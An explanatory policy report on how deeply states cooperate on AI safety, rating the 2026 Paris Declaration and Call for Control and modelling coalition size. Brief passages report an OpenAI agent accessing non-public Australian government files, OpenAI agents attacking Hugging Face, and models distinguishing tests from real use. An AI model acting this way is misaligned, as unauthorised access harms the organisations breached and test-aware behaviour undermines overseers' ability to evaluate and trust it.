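# How deeply states with different rules can cooperate on AI safety

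## What depth of cooperation means, and which states cooperate on AI safety

International cooperation on AI safety means governments working together to understand and limit the dangers of advanced AI. It ranges from exchanging test results to negotiating treaties. Most of it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these models, but people almost everywhere use them and can be harmed by them.

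Cooperation on AI safety in its present form began in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and India, and several governments set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. AI has since become a major subject in diplomacy. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

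Each state keeps its own laws while cooperating, and those laws differ a great deal. This makes it hard to tell which agreements change what governments do and which present what the signatories were already doing as commitments.

### Depth, breadth and compliance

The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measured a treaty's depth by the difference between what it requires of states and what they would have done without it. Suppose a country's tariff is 20 percent and has been falling by one point a year, and a treaty obliges the country to reach 15 percent within five years. The treaty has a depth of five points if the baseline is the tariff at signing, but zero if the baseline is the trend, because the tariff would have fallen to 15 percent anyway. Downs and colleagues accept either baseline and admit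 that both are crude. They would have preferred to measure how much of the benefit of perfect cooperation a treaty captures, but hardly anyone can say what the perfect treaty would look like.

Scholars of international political economy often use "deep" in a different sense, to describe agreements that cover domestic matters such as social and environmental standards. An AI agreement can easily be deep in this sense, since it deals with domestic rules, without changing what any signatory does.

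An agreement can be deeper for one state than for another, because depth depends on what each state would have done without it. In early 2026, testing bodies from ten governments published a list of points on which they agreed about evaluations, the structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), which described the consensus as reflecting many of the US member's ongoing efforts. The list therefore probably changed little for the United States, but it may have required more change from a member with a younger institute.

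Breadth is the number of states that join. Compliance is whether they then do what they promised, and it misleads people more often than breadth does, because a good compliance record looks like success. Downs and colleagues compare people who judge treaties by compliance to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, yet its orchestras make as few mistakes as those in the neighboring district, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She never checks whether her orchestras have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

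Downs and colleagues were arguing against a "managerial" school of scholars, who had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties without much enforcement and inferred that enforcement matters little. They answered with a model in which two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other suspends the deal for a time. A suspension of two periods is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 percent. Beyond a cut of about 37 percent, not even permanent suspension would deter cheating, because the gain from cheating grows faster with the size of the cut than the gain from the treaty does.

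Those figures depend on payoffs that Downs and colleagues assumed, so the 37 doesn't transfer to AI. The direction of the result still holds wherever a state would profit from breaking the rule, for example by letting its developers skip an expensive test that foreign rivals have to run. It applies much less to pure coordination, such as a common format for incident reports, because no state gains by deviating.

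### Five levels of depth

Negotiators need a measure of depth that is easier to apply than a counterfactual. This report uses its own five-level scale, set out below with an example from outside AI for each level.

1. **Exchange of information.** National weather services send one another their observations through the World Meteorological Organization.
2. **Shared test methods and joint tests.** National measurement institutes weigh the same reference mass in turn and compare their readings.
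3. **Common incident reporting.** Under the International Health Regulations, a state notifies the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may amount to an international emergency.
4. **Recognition of each other's assessments.** Medicines regulators in the EU and the United States rely on each other's factory inspections and mostly do not repeat them.
5. **Binding common rules with outside verification.** The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons, and inspectors from an international organisation visit the sites that states declare.

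A state gives up a little more discretion at each level. At the first, it decides what to send. By the third, it may have to disclose something embarrassing because of an event it did not choose, and at the fourth it relies on the judgement of foreign officials.

The scale ranks kinds of commitment, which is only a proxy for depth. A binding treaty that wrote down existing practice would rank at level five but change almost nothing. A promise to share information could be a deep commitment for a government that would otherwise have kept it secret. States can also start at a middle level of the scale. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, although China is not part of the network of testing bodies that the United States belongs to.

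### What each state does at home, and why

How much an agreement changes what a state does depends on the state's existing approach. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, distinguishes three approaches among the largest jurisdictions: the EU uses binding law graded by risk, the United States relies on market-led voluntary measures, and China uses state-directed controls for each sector. Most other states that matter for current agreements fall somewhere between these.

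| Jurisdiction | Approach to advanced AI | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | One AI Act, with duties that rise with the risk | Binding |
| United States | Federal reliance on developers' commitments; separate laws in some states, including California | Voluntary federally, binding in those states |
| China | Algorithm registries, rules for generative AI, mandatory labels on synthetic content | Binding |
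| United Kingdom | Government testing by agreement with developers; existing regulators cover their own sectors | Mostly voluntary for frontier models |
| Japan | A 2025 law that promotes AI and sets no penalties, plus guidelines | Mostly voluntary |
| South Korea | An AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, that joins promotion with some duties | Binding, with a light touch |
| Singapore | Government frameworks and testing tools that firms may adopt | Mostly voluntary |

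Under Article 1, the EU's AI Act aims to make the single market work and to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Because the EU has to hold 27 national markets together, it habitually uses common binding rules, and it is open to something similar abroad. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed a September 2026 statement on AI. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes the statement as asking UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

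The United States rejects that idea. On 23 September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". President Trump had proposed the word "superintelligence" a day earlier as a replacement for "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Kratsios gave a democratic reason and an economic one. He said that the American people's representatives will legislate for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their own people. He also wants "permissionless innovation", and Trump describes AI as a race with China that the United States must win.

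Kratsios had already told the Council much the same in September 2025, as Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reported, and he repeated it at the India summit in February 2026.

The United States is still open to more limited cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues, and that officials were already talking to allies about responses to certain national security threats. Kratsios told the Council that bodies like it should share best practices so that countries can build capacity at home, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Sharing practices belongs to the first two levels of the scale, while the American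 objection applies to level five and to any central authority. But Kratsios also warned that dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", so American negotiators may well see even a modest step as the start of that drift.

China regulates AI tightly at home and argues for more international governance, preferably through the UN. It has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and it presents access to AI as a matter of development. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that states should give equal weight to development and security. He also attacked exclusive technology clubs, apparently referring to the United States. According to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he warned that such clubs would fragment technical standards and leave systems incompatible. Yet China's name was not on the September statement that von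 der Leyen endorsed. A negotiator can therefore infer little from China's general support for the UN about whether it would accept foreign inspectors.

In the British foreign ministry's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband argued that governments should act because they cannot hand their first duty, protecting their people, to private companies. He asked for rigorous testing and enough visibility to see what companies are doing, and noted that the leading developers have already offered that visibility. Britain relies on such offers at home while it works towards a single set of global principles and standards, which it wants to pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. It differs sharply from the United States on that global aim, although Miliband described the two countries as working "hand in glove" on safety.

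In Asia, the lighter approaches have more to do with catching up. Japan's government said its 2025 law had to both encourage AI and address its risks, because the country lagged in developing and using the technology and many citizens were uneasy about it. South Korea's AI Basic Act names people's rights and dignity alongside national competitiveness. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's explanation of why Singapore had joined the September statement. He said that the country wants to harness AI for its people, and that effective safeguards need other countries because the risks cross borders.

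### The coalitions

The group that does the most technical work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It grew out of an agreement at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy joined the Seoul agreement but are not listed as members of the network.

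The Network's members dropped "safety institutes" from its name in December 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute coordinates the Network in 2026, and its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents the change as a new focus on the science behind evaluation. NIST, by contrast, says the US participates to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. When the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* compared the members in 2024, only the EU's AI Office had regulatory powers. The others could advise a regulator but could not order a developer to do anything.

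The September statement is the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched on 21 September 2026. Hindustan Times counted 22 leaders behind it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security followed on 9 November 2026. Canada is among the states that back it, and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens by stating a shared responsibility to build advanced AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available.

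The UN's own dialogue on AI governance is open to every member state, so it is not a coalition in the sense of a group of only some states. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the dialogue was launched on 25 September 2025 as a yearly meeting on safe development, gaps in capacity and how well national rules fit together.

### Why cooperate, and what it costs

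An AI system developed in one country can cause harm in another. In September 2026 Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an AI agent developed by OpenAI had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. The Australian government has little control over how OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, trains and tests its models. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that none of its members could contain the threat alone.

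Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. Its 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain capabilities quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave their people exposed. The report makes no policy recommendations, but the dilemma gives states a reason to share what they observe, since an incident in one country is evidence for all the others.

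Testing is a second reason to cooperate. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Good tests therefore take more skill to build, and few governments can pay for that on their own. The Centre for Future Generations put the British institute's funding at £100 million and the American one's at $10 million for 2024/25. If every institute duplicates this work, most will build worse tests than they could together, and developers will have to go through all of them.

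Governments also worry that firms will move to whichever jurisdiction regulates them least. As in the tariff model, each state would like the others to be strict while leaving its own firms unrestricted. Public evidence that frontier developers have actually relocated for this reason is thin. The closest example in the Security Council debate involved a company that uses AI models rather than a frontier developer. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said that the firm turned to a Chinese model for its defence because it was less restricted than comparable American tools. The firm switched within days, which at least suggests that strict rules in one country can send business to another.

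The American argument against deeper cooperation is, in its most general form, about sovereignty. Voters can remove the legislators who wrote a bad national rule, but they have much less control over a rule that twenty governments negotiated, and less still over a finding by foreign testers that their own regulator has promised to accept.

International rules are also slower to adapt. A parliament can amend its own statute, but a treaty usually changes only when its parties agree again. This worsens the first horn of the evidence dilemma, because a mistaken measure is harder to correct once it is in a treaty. Cyber diplomacy is a discouraging precedent for frontier AI, which changes within months. According to the Indian Express column, a UN group of experts first met in 2004 and produced its eleven norms of responsible state behaviour only in 2015, all of them voluntary.

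The objection is strongest against fixed rules and fairly weak against the lower levels of the scale. States can revise a shared test method without a treaty conference, and joint tests produce the evidence that is missing according to the dilemma. But information alone does not oblige developers to act. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most risk management remains voluntary.

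Some states also give up more control than others when they accept outside rules. A state that hosts frontier developers gives up control it already has. Finland and Norway, which have few or no frontier developers, give up far less and stand to gain some say over models that companies build elsewhere.

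## How to judge how deep an agreement goes

Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026, and seven weeks later both signed the Paris Declaration. The two texts address many of the same topics, including testing, common standards and incident reports. But the Declaration's signatories promised to do several things themselves, while the Call's signatories mostly told others what to do. Headlines rarely mentioned this difference. Readers can find such differences, in treaties as well as declarations, by taking five steps in order.

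1. Write down what each party would have done without the agreement.
2. List the verbs that oblige someone, and note who that someone is.
3. Rate each promise for legal obligation, precision and delegation to outsiders.
4. Look for a deadline, money, a named body and a consequence for failure.
5. Assign a level on the five-level scale.

### From the baseline to the level

The assessor first has to work out what each party would have done without the agreement, because a text read on its own nearly always looks deeper than it is. For governments, the evidence is in statutes in force, bills before a parliament, published budgets and earlier declarations. Company practice counts too, and its trend matters more than its state on the day of signing. Many developers already publish safety frameworks, so a promise by a large one to do the same would add little. The assessor will sometimes have to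 guess.

The choice of a single verb can determine whether a government signs an agreement. In the last hours of the 2015 Paris climate conference, the American delegation noticed that under the text, developed countries "shall" set economy-wide emission targets, where it had expected "should". "Shall" would have made setting targets a legal duty, which the Senate would probably have had to approve. The conference secretariat changed the word back to "should" as a drafting error.

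Declarations seldom contain "shall", and the strongest verbs they commonly use are "commit to" and "agree to". "Recognise", "acknowledge" and "welcome" express an opinion, which a government can hold without doing anything. A government that agrees to "explore" something has promised only to discuss it. The grammatical subject matters as much as the verb, because leaders can sign a sentence about what companies or the UN ought to do without committing their own governments to anything.

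*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues, 2000) provides the usual tool for rating promises, which distinguishes three properties of an international rule. Obligation is how far the rule legally binds a state, from an unconditional duty down to an explicit statement that nobody intends to be bound. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, and the least precise rules are so vague that nobody could tell whether a party had complied. Delegation is the authority states give third parties to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules. It is highest where a court can issue binding judgments and lowest where states just bargain.

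Whether an agreement is legally binding, how precise it is, and whether an outside body can rule on disputes can vary independently. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were binding and very precise, but no outside body could rule on a dispute. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was not legally binding, yet its human rights passages were specific enough for dissidents in Eastern Europe to hold their governments to them. A non-binding AI agreement might work the same way if it contains promises that critics at home can quote.

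Neither the rank of the signatories nor the title of a text determines whether it is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice treated minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain as a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister insisted that he had never meant to conclude one. Governments that want no legal obligation therefore often say so in the text. British and Norwegian ministers did this on 12 November 2026, three days after the Paris meeting. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ends by stating that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law, which puts it at the bottom of the obligation scale.

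The British-Norwegian statement is fairly specific about who should work together. The UK AI Security Institute and AI Norway are to share good practice on testing and evaluation, and one ministry in each country coordinates the work. But it is a level one text, because the ministers only committed to "explore" this, without dates and subject to available resources.

Deadlines, budgets, named bodies and consequences for noncompliance should be checked separately because governments find them hard to promise. If an official cannot tell from the text who is responsible for a task, probably no one is responsible for it.

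In the final step, the level should reflect the most demanding firm commitment by an identifiable party. Texts usually mention more than the parties promise, so anything higher that the text only mentions should be noted separately.

### What a compliance record can show

The five steps don't measure compliance, because a good record may only mean that the agreement was easy to keep, just as the school orchestras described by Downs and colleagues may play well only because the piece is easy. Suppose ten states promise to test frontier models before release, and a year later nine of them do, so compliance is 90 percent. If eight were already testing, the promise required something new of only two states, and one of those failed. Compliance among the states that had to change is 50 percent.

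A vague text can have an even better compliance record. The signatories of the Paris Declaration recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Each of them complied with that clause by signing, and it is hard to think of later conduct that would breach it.

The managerial school interprets good compliance records more favourably. In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep their treaties, because they negotiate them to suit their interests and because reopening every decision would take a lot of time and effort. They attributed most failures to ambiguous language, a lack of money or expertise, or the time that change takes. Because punishment does little about these problems, they preferred reports, reviews, technical help and steady pressure on governments to explain themselves.

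They wrote three years before Downs and colleagues, but their point about time is also the school's main reply to the charge of shallowness. Governments may sign a weak first agreement intending to strengthen it later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties to little more than researching the ozone layer and sharing information about it. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set dates for cutting production of the chemicals that damage it. A judgment based on the Vienna Convention alone would have badly underestimated the effort.

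The ozone case also gives some support to Downs and colleagues, because the deeper agreement, the Montreal Protocol, came with a means of enforcement in its restrictions on trade with states that stay outside it. Many first texts are never followed by a second. An assessor can at least check whether a shallow text contains anything that would lead to a deeper one, such as a review date, a secretariat or a next meeting. The Paris Declaration has none of these, although it is open to more signatures.

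The managerial view seems right where states lack the capacity to comply. Sierra Leone signed in Paris but is not a member of the Network of testing bodies. If it publishes no evaluations, the most likely reason will be a shortage of people to run them, which a penalty would not fix.

### Turning depth into a number

Trade scholars have hundreds of agreements to compare, so they count provisions. *The Design of International Trade Agreements* (Dür, Baccini and Elsig, 2014) introduced a database called DESTA, which at first covered 587 agreements. The simpler of its two depth indexes runs from zero to seven. An agreement gets one point for cutting nearly all tariffs to zero, and one point each for substantive provisions on services, investment, standards, public procurement, competition and intellectual property. Merely stating a wish to cooperate on a subject earns no point. The second index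 estimates depth statistically from 48 coded items.

The index is easy to reproduce and measures something real, since Dür and colleagues found that deep agreements account for most of the increase in trade that follows such deals. But the coders work from the text, so they do not know what each country would have done without the agreement. A competition chapter adds the same point whether it copies a country's existing statute or forces the country to write its first one. The simple index also gives all seven items equal weight and cannot show whether anyone applied them.

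Counting the subjects an agreement covers also doesn't show whether its commitments are legally enforceable. In *Beyond the WTO?*, Horn, Mavroidis and Sapir (2010) compared European and American trade agreements and found that the European ones covered many more subjects outside the rules of the World Trade Organization. Much of that extra coverage was not legally enforceable, a pattern they called "legal inflation".

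The Paris Declaration touches on evaluation, technical standards, publication, liability, shutdown, open-weight models, corporate governance, incidents and whistleblowers. An index that gave AI agreements one point per topic would score it very highly, even though it contains no duty that a court could enforce.

### The Paris Declaration, clause by clause

The official copies of the Declaration differ slightly. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both list verification among the areas where participants agreed that results were urgent. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada omits the word and may be an earlier draft. This difference doesn't affect the rating, because even the Dutch copy mentions verification only in its account of the discussion, not in any of the commitments.

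The nine governments on the Dutch list started from quite different baselines. France, Finland and the Netherlands apply the EU's AI Act, which already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Britain, Canada, France and Japan belong to the Network, so they were already working on shared test methods. Bahrain, Norway and Sierra Leone had less in place. Among the companies, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below those thresholds.

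In the first commitment, policymakers, researchers and developers "are committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The wording is firm, but three large groups share the commitment, so no single party will have broken it if the framework never appears. The details are conditional, saying that common standards and tools "would" support the framework. The most precise part is the list of dangers, which covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The signatories recognise the role that the Network "can play" but don't give it a task. For Network members, the main addition is that developers have promised to take part.

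The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format. This is a better promise because outsiders can check whether a signatory has published anything. Many developers already release reports on new models, each in its own layout, so only the common format would be new. Global News considered the format valuable because comparable results would be clearer than the cryptic warnings that companies often issue about their own models. However, nobody has defined "non-sensitive", so a signatory could class nearly everything as sensitive and publish almost nothing without breaking its promise.

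The signatories write of "creating" a shared public repository, but say only that it "could encompass" test protocols, benchmarking tools and the results of stress tests. They name no host or budget. This is still one of the easier promises to check, because in a year anyone can see whether the repository exists.

Developers alone commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down the model operations they control, "including during training and internal use". That phrase gives the clause some depth, because product rules often apply only once a company releases a model. But any company that runs a model on its own servers can already switch it off, and the clause sets no conditions under which it must. The Seoul commitments were more demanding about when to stop. The text's examples of fail-safe mechanisms also include "restrictions", which fall short of a shutdown. The clause doesn't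 cover copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer doesn't control them.

Two other passages show how much qualifiers can weaken a commitment. Developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Because the second passage ties the commitment to existing practices, a developer that changes nothing has a good case that it has complied.

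In the Declaration's strictest wording, the signatories commit to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those "established or recognized by competent national authorities". If a country's authorities have set no standard for frontier models, there is nothing to comply with. The wording suits governments that want to keep their own systems. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Japan's Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

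The signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" for incidents, but the wording on how to do this is weaker. They "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements, agreeing on how to classify incidents, and exploring whether a mechanism would help. Governments make a firmer commitment to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. This could require a new service, or even a new law, in a country that has neither.

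Assessors should work from the signed text, because press accounts tend to replace these verbs with stronger ones. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on a communiqué from the French presidency, reported that the signatories will study the creation of a cooperation mechanism and that policymakers committed themselves to clarifying liability for large-scale harm. In the Declaration, the signatories only recognise the value of exploring whether a mechanism would help and "recognize the need" for clear legal frameworks.

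The Declaration's obligations are all political, and the signatories delegate no authority to anyone. It sets no deadlines, provides no money and imposes no penalties. It names one international body but assigns it no task. The most demanding firm joint commitments are to common evaluation methods and comparable published results, which puts the Declaration at level two. It mentions common incident reporting, which is level three, but does not firmly promise it.

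### The Call for Control compared

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is much shorter. Its signatories "call for" companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They call for governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also call for UN members to explore creating an international institution.

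Only the request to governments clearly concerns the signatories' own conduct, and even that is addressed to governments in general. The passage on testing is also stranger than the coverage suggested, because the leaders call for "mandatory" testing but ask companies to put it in their own protocols and do not promise to legislate for it. A company can later drop a requirement it set for itself.

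As Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, the Call is not binding, creates no agency or testing regime, and sets no capability thresholds. It covers higher levels than the Paris text, up to outside verification at level five, but its signatories do not firmly commit even to level one.

| | Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government signatories | Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, and the European Commission | Nine on the Dutch list, six on the Canadian one |
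| Company signatories | None | Nine on the Dutch list, ten on the Canadian one |
| Strongest verb | "Call for" | "Commit to" |
| Who should act | Companies, governments in general, UN members | The signatories themselves |
| Obligation | Close to none | Political promises |
| Precision | Low | Mostly low; higher on shutdown mechanisms and publication |
| Delegation | None; UN members should explore an institution | None |
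| Deadline, money, penalty | None | None |
| Highest level mentioned | Five | Three, apart from a reference to verification in two copies |
| Highest level promised | None | Two |

The two lists of signatories differ. The Canadian page, which carries a note that the statement "is being updated", lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. It also lists four supporters from civil society, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. The Dutch copy of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, all of which took part in the meeting. That evening Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still counted six countries. Nine is probably the better figure, and Global News also counted Japan among the endorsers. However, the Dutch copy omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company that the Canadian page includes.

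The country count for the Call also varies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21 countries plus the Commission. The Finnish page lists 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is the Commission's president, so it covers 20 countries.

Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway appear on both lists. Germany, Australia, Singapore and Kenya signed the Call but are not on the Paris lists, while France, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone signed only in Paris. The Paris group of governments is less than half the size of the Call's and includes four of the Network's ten members, compared with the Call's five. Its advantage is that the developers of several leading models signed too, though Google and Meta did not. Neither the United States nor China signed either text, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris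 meeting.

### Does the Paris text lack teeth?

The French AI safety group CeSIA thinks so, as Stanciuc reported the day after the signing. Stanciuc also noted that the text has no shared risk limits. This is a serious gap, because developers can run the same tests and still reach opposite conclusions about whether a model is safe enough to release. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how well they could work without the two countries that lead in AI.

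Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content, but objected that nobody has the job of following it up. He also said that without regulators such promises "will never work" because they have not worked before. He is right that the text gives nobody the job of following up, but his prediction goes a bit too far. More developers have published safety frameworks since the Seoul summit, and voluntary promises may have contributed to that, but new laws in Europe and California make it hard to say how much.

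The French presidency promotes the Declaration as the first to bring together commitments from AI companies in support of a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. Companies had already made commitments at Seoul, so the main novelty is that developers and governments have now signed one text with promises from each. This is useful because developers hold most of the information about their models and can shut them down, but cannot become parties to a treaty. A joint text also gives developers a say in the wording, and the clause on independent evaluators may well have been heavily qualified to get them to sign.

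President Macron described the outcome as commitments from everyone to better independent evaluation and sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and to more responsibility for developers. His supporters could add the managerial argument that governments and companies need a common vocabulary before they can agree on anything stricter. That argument is less convincing because the participants did not agree when to meet again.

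Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, criticised the Call for a different reason. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he welcomed the effort to avert harm but argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He said the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against computer attacks, and by making developers liable. He argued that prison terms for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible conduct. He has a good point where such laws exist and the authorities can reach the companies, but his approach offers much less to Kenya or Moldova, which signed the Call and have little power over developers in California.

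## Choosing members when breadth and depth conflict

Governments that signed the Paris Declaration promised more than those that signed the Call for Control, but there were fewer than half as many of them. Two texts are weak evidence, but most negotiators would recognise the pattern. Demanding agreements deter reluctant states, so drafters seem to have to choose between many members that promise little and a few that promise a lot. Political scientists and economists have worked out when drafters actually face this choice, mostly by studying trade and environmental treaties, but AI differs from those cases in important ways.

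### The least ambitious programme

Suppose five states are negotiating a common rule on how long independent testers may examine a frontier model before its developer releases it. The longest periods they would accept are one, three, five, eight and ten weeks. If all five have to agree, the rule will be one week, because the laxest state can veto anything longer. The other four could agree on three weeks, and the two strictest on eight.

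In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious programme. He wrote that where every significant party has to consent, collective action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Hovi and Sprinz explain in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006) that the law assumes states care only about their own payoffs and judge a proposal purely on its merits.

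Payments and pressure can lead a reluctant state to accept an agreement it could veto. In the 1980s, the members of what is now the EU negotiated limits on emissions from large power plants. Britain was the least willing member and could have vetoed the limits, but it gave in after the other governments compensated its allies and it stood alone.

Underdal later added that only "pivotal" states, those an agreement cannot do without, have a veto. Even a superpower may not be pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force after the United States had rejected it. But a treaty can survive without a state whose participation is necessary to solve the problem. Neither the United States nor China had to cut emissions under Kyoto, and world emissions kept rising.

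Majority voting would also weaken the law, though governments use it less than their treaties allow. In a database of environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity and consensus made up 47 percent of the formal decision rules but 79 percent of the rules governments followed in practice. Majority voting hardly matters for AI declarations, because no majority can make a government sign one.

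### Why stable coalitions tend to be small

Excluding the laxest state allows a stricter rule, but that state still benefits from the others' efforts, and its example may tempt them to leave too. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states. An agreement therefore lasts only if no member would gain by leaving, and it stops growing when no outsider would gain by joining.

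A simple version of his model has ten identical states, each deciding how much effort to put into safety. Each unit of effort by any state gives every state a benefit of *b*. An effort of *e* costs the state making it *ce*²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last. A state acting alone stops at an effort of *b*/*c*, because any more would cost it more than it gains. The members of a coalition of *k* states also count the benefit to each other, so each makes *k* times that effort.

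With *N* states in total, each member gets (*b*²/*c*)(*N* − *k* + *k*²/2). Each outsider gets more, (*b*²/*c*)(*N* − *k* + *k*² − 1/2), because it benefits from the same total effort but contributes only a small share. The payoffs for ten states, in units of *b*²/*c*, are as follows.

| Members | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | Average payoff | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
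| None | – | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 11.2 | 4% |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 14.3 | 12% |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 18.5 | 22% |
| 10 | 50 | – | 50 | 100% |

The largest stable coalition has three members. If one of them left, it would be an outsider to a coalition of two and get 11.5, the same as it gets by staying. A fourth state's payoff would fall from 15.5 to 14 if it joined. All ten states would be far better off cooperating fully, but then any one could leave and get 81.5 while the other nine kept cooperating.

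With more states, the largest stable coalition achieves even less. If *N* is 100, it still has three members and captures about a tenth of one percent of the possible gain. Barrett concluded that such agreements can do little when many countries share a problem. But *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a different model and finds that, depending on the problem, full cooperation may be unsustainable with only three countries or sustainable with 200.

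The least realistic assumption for AI is that the states are identical. Suppose only two of the ten states host frontier developers, and only those two can make any effort. A coalition of the other eight then achieves nothing, while a coalition of the two developer states is stable and captures about 21 percent of the possible gain. This example exaggerates, because the other eight could still pay for testing or restrict what developers sell to them, but it shows that the number of members is a poor guide to a coalition's effect.

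Differences between states don't automatically make cooperation easier. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) modelled two types of country, one of which suffers more from pollution. They found that stable coalitions were very small, and no larger than those among identical countries. In some other models, coalitions do grow when the countries that suffer most pay the others to join.

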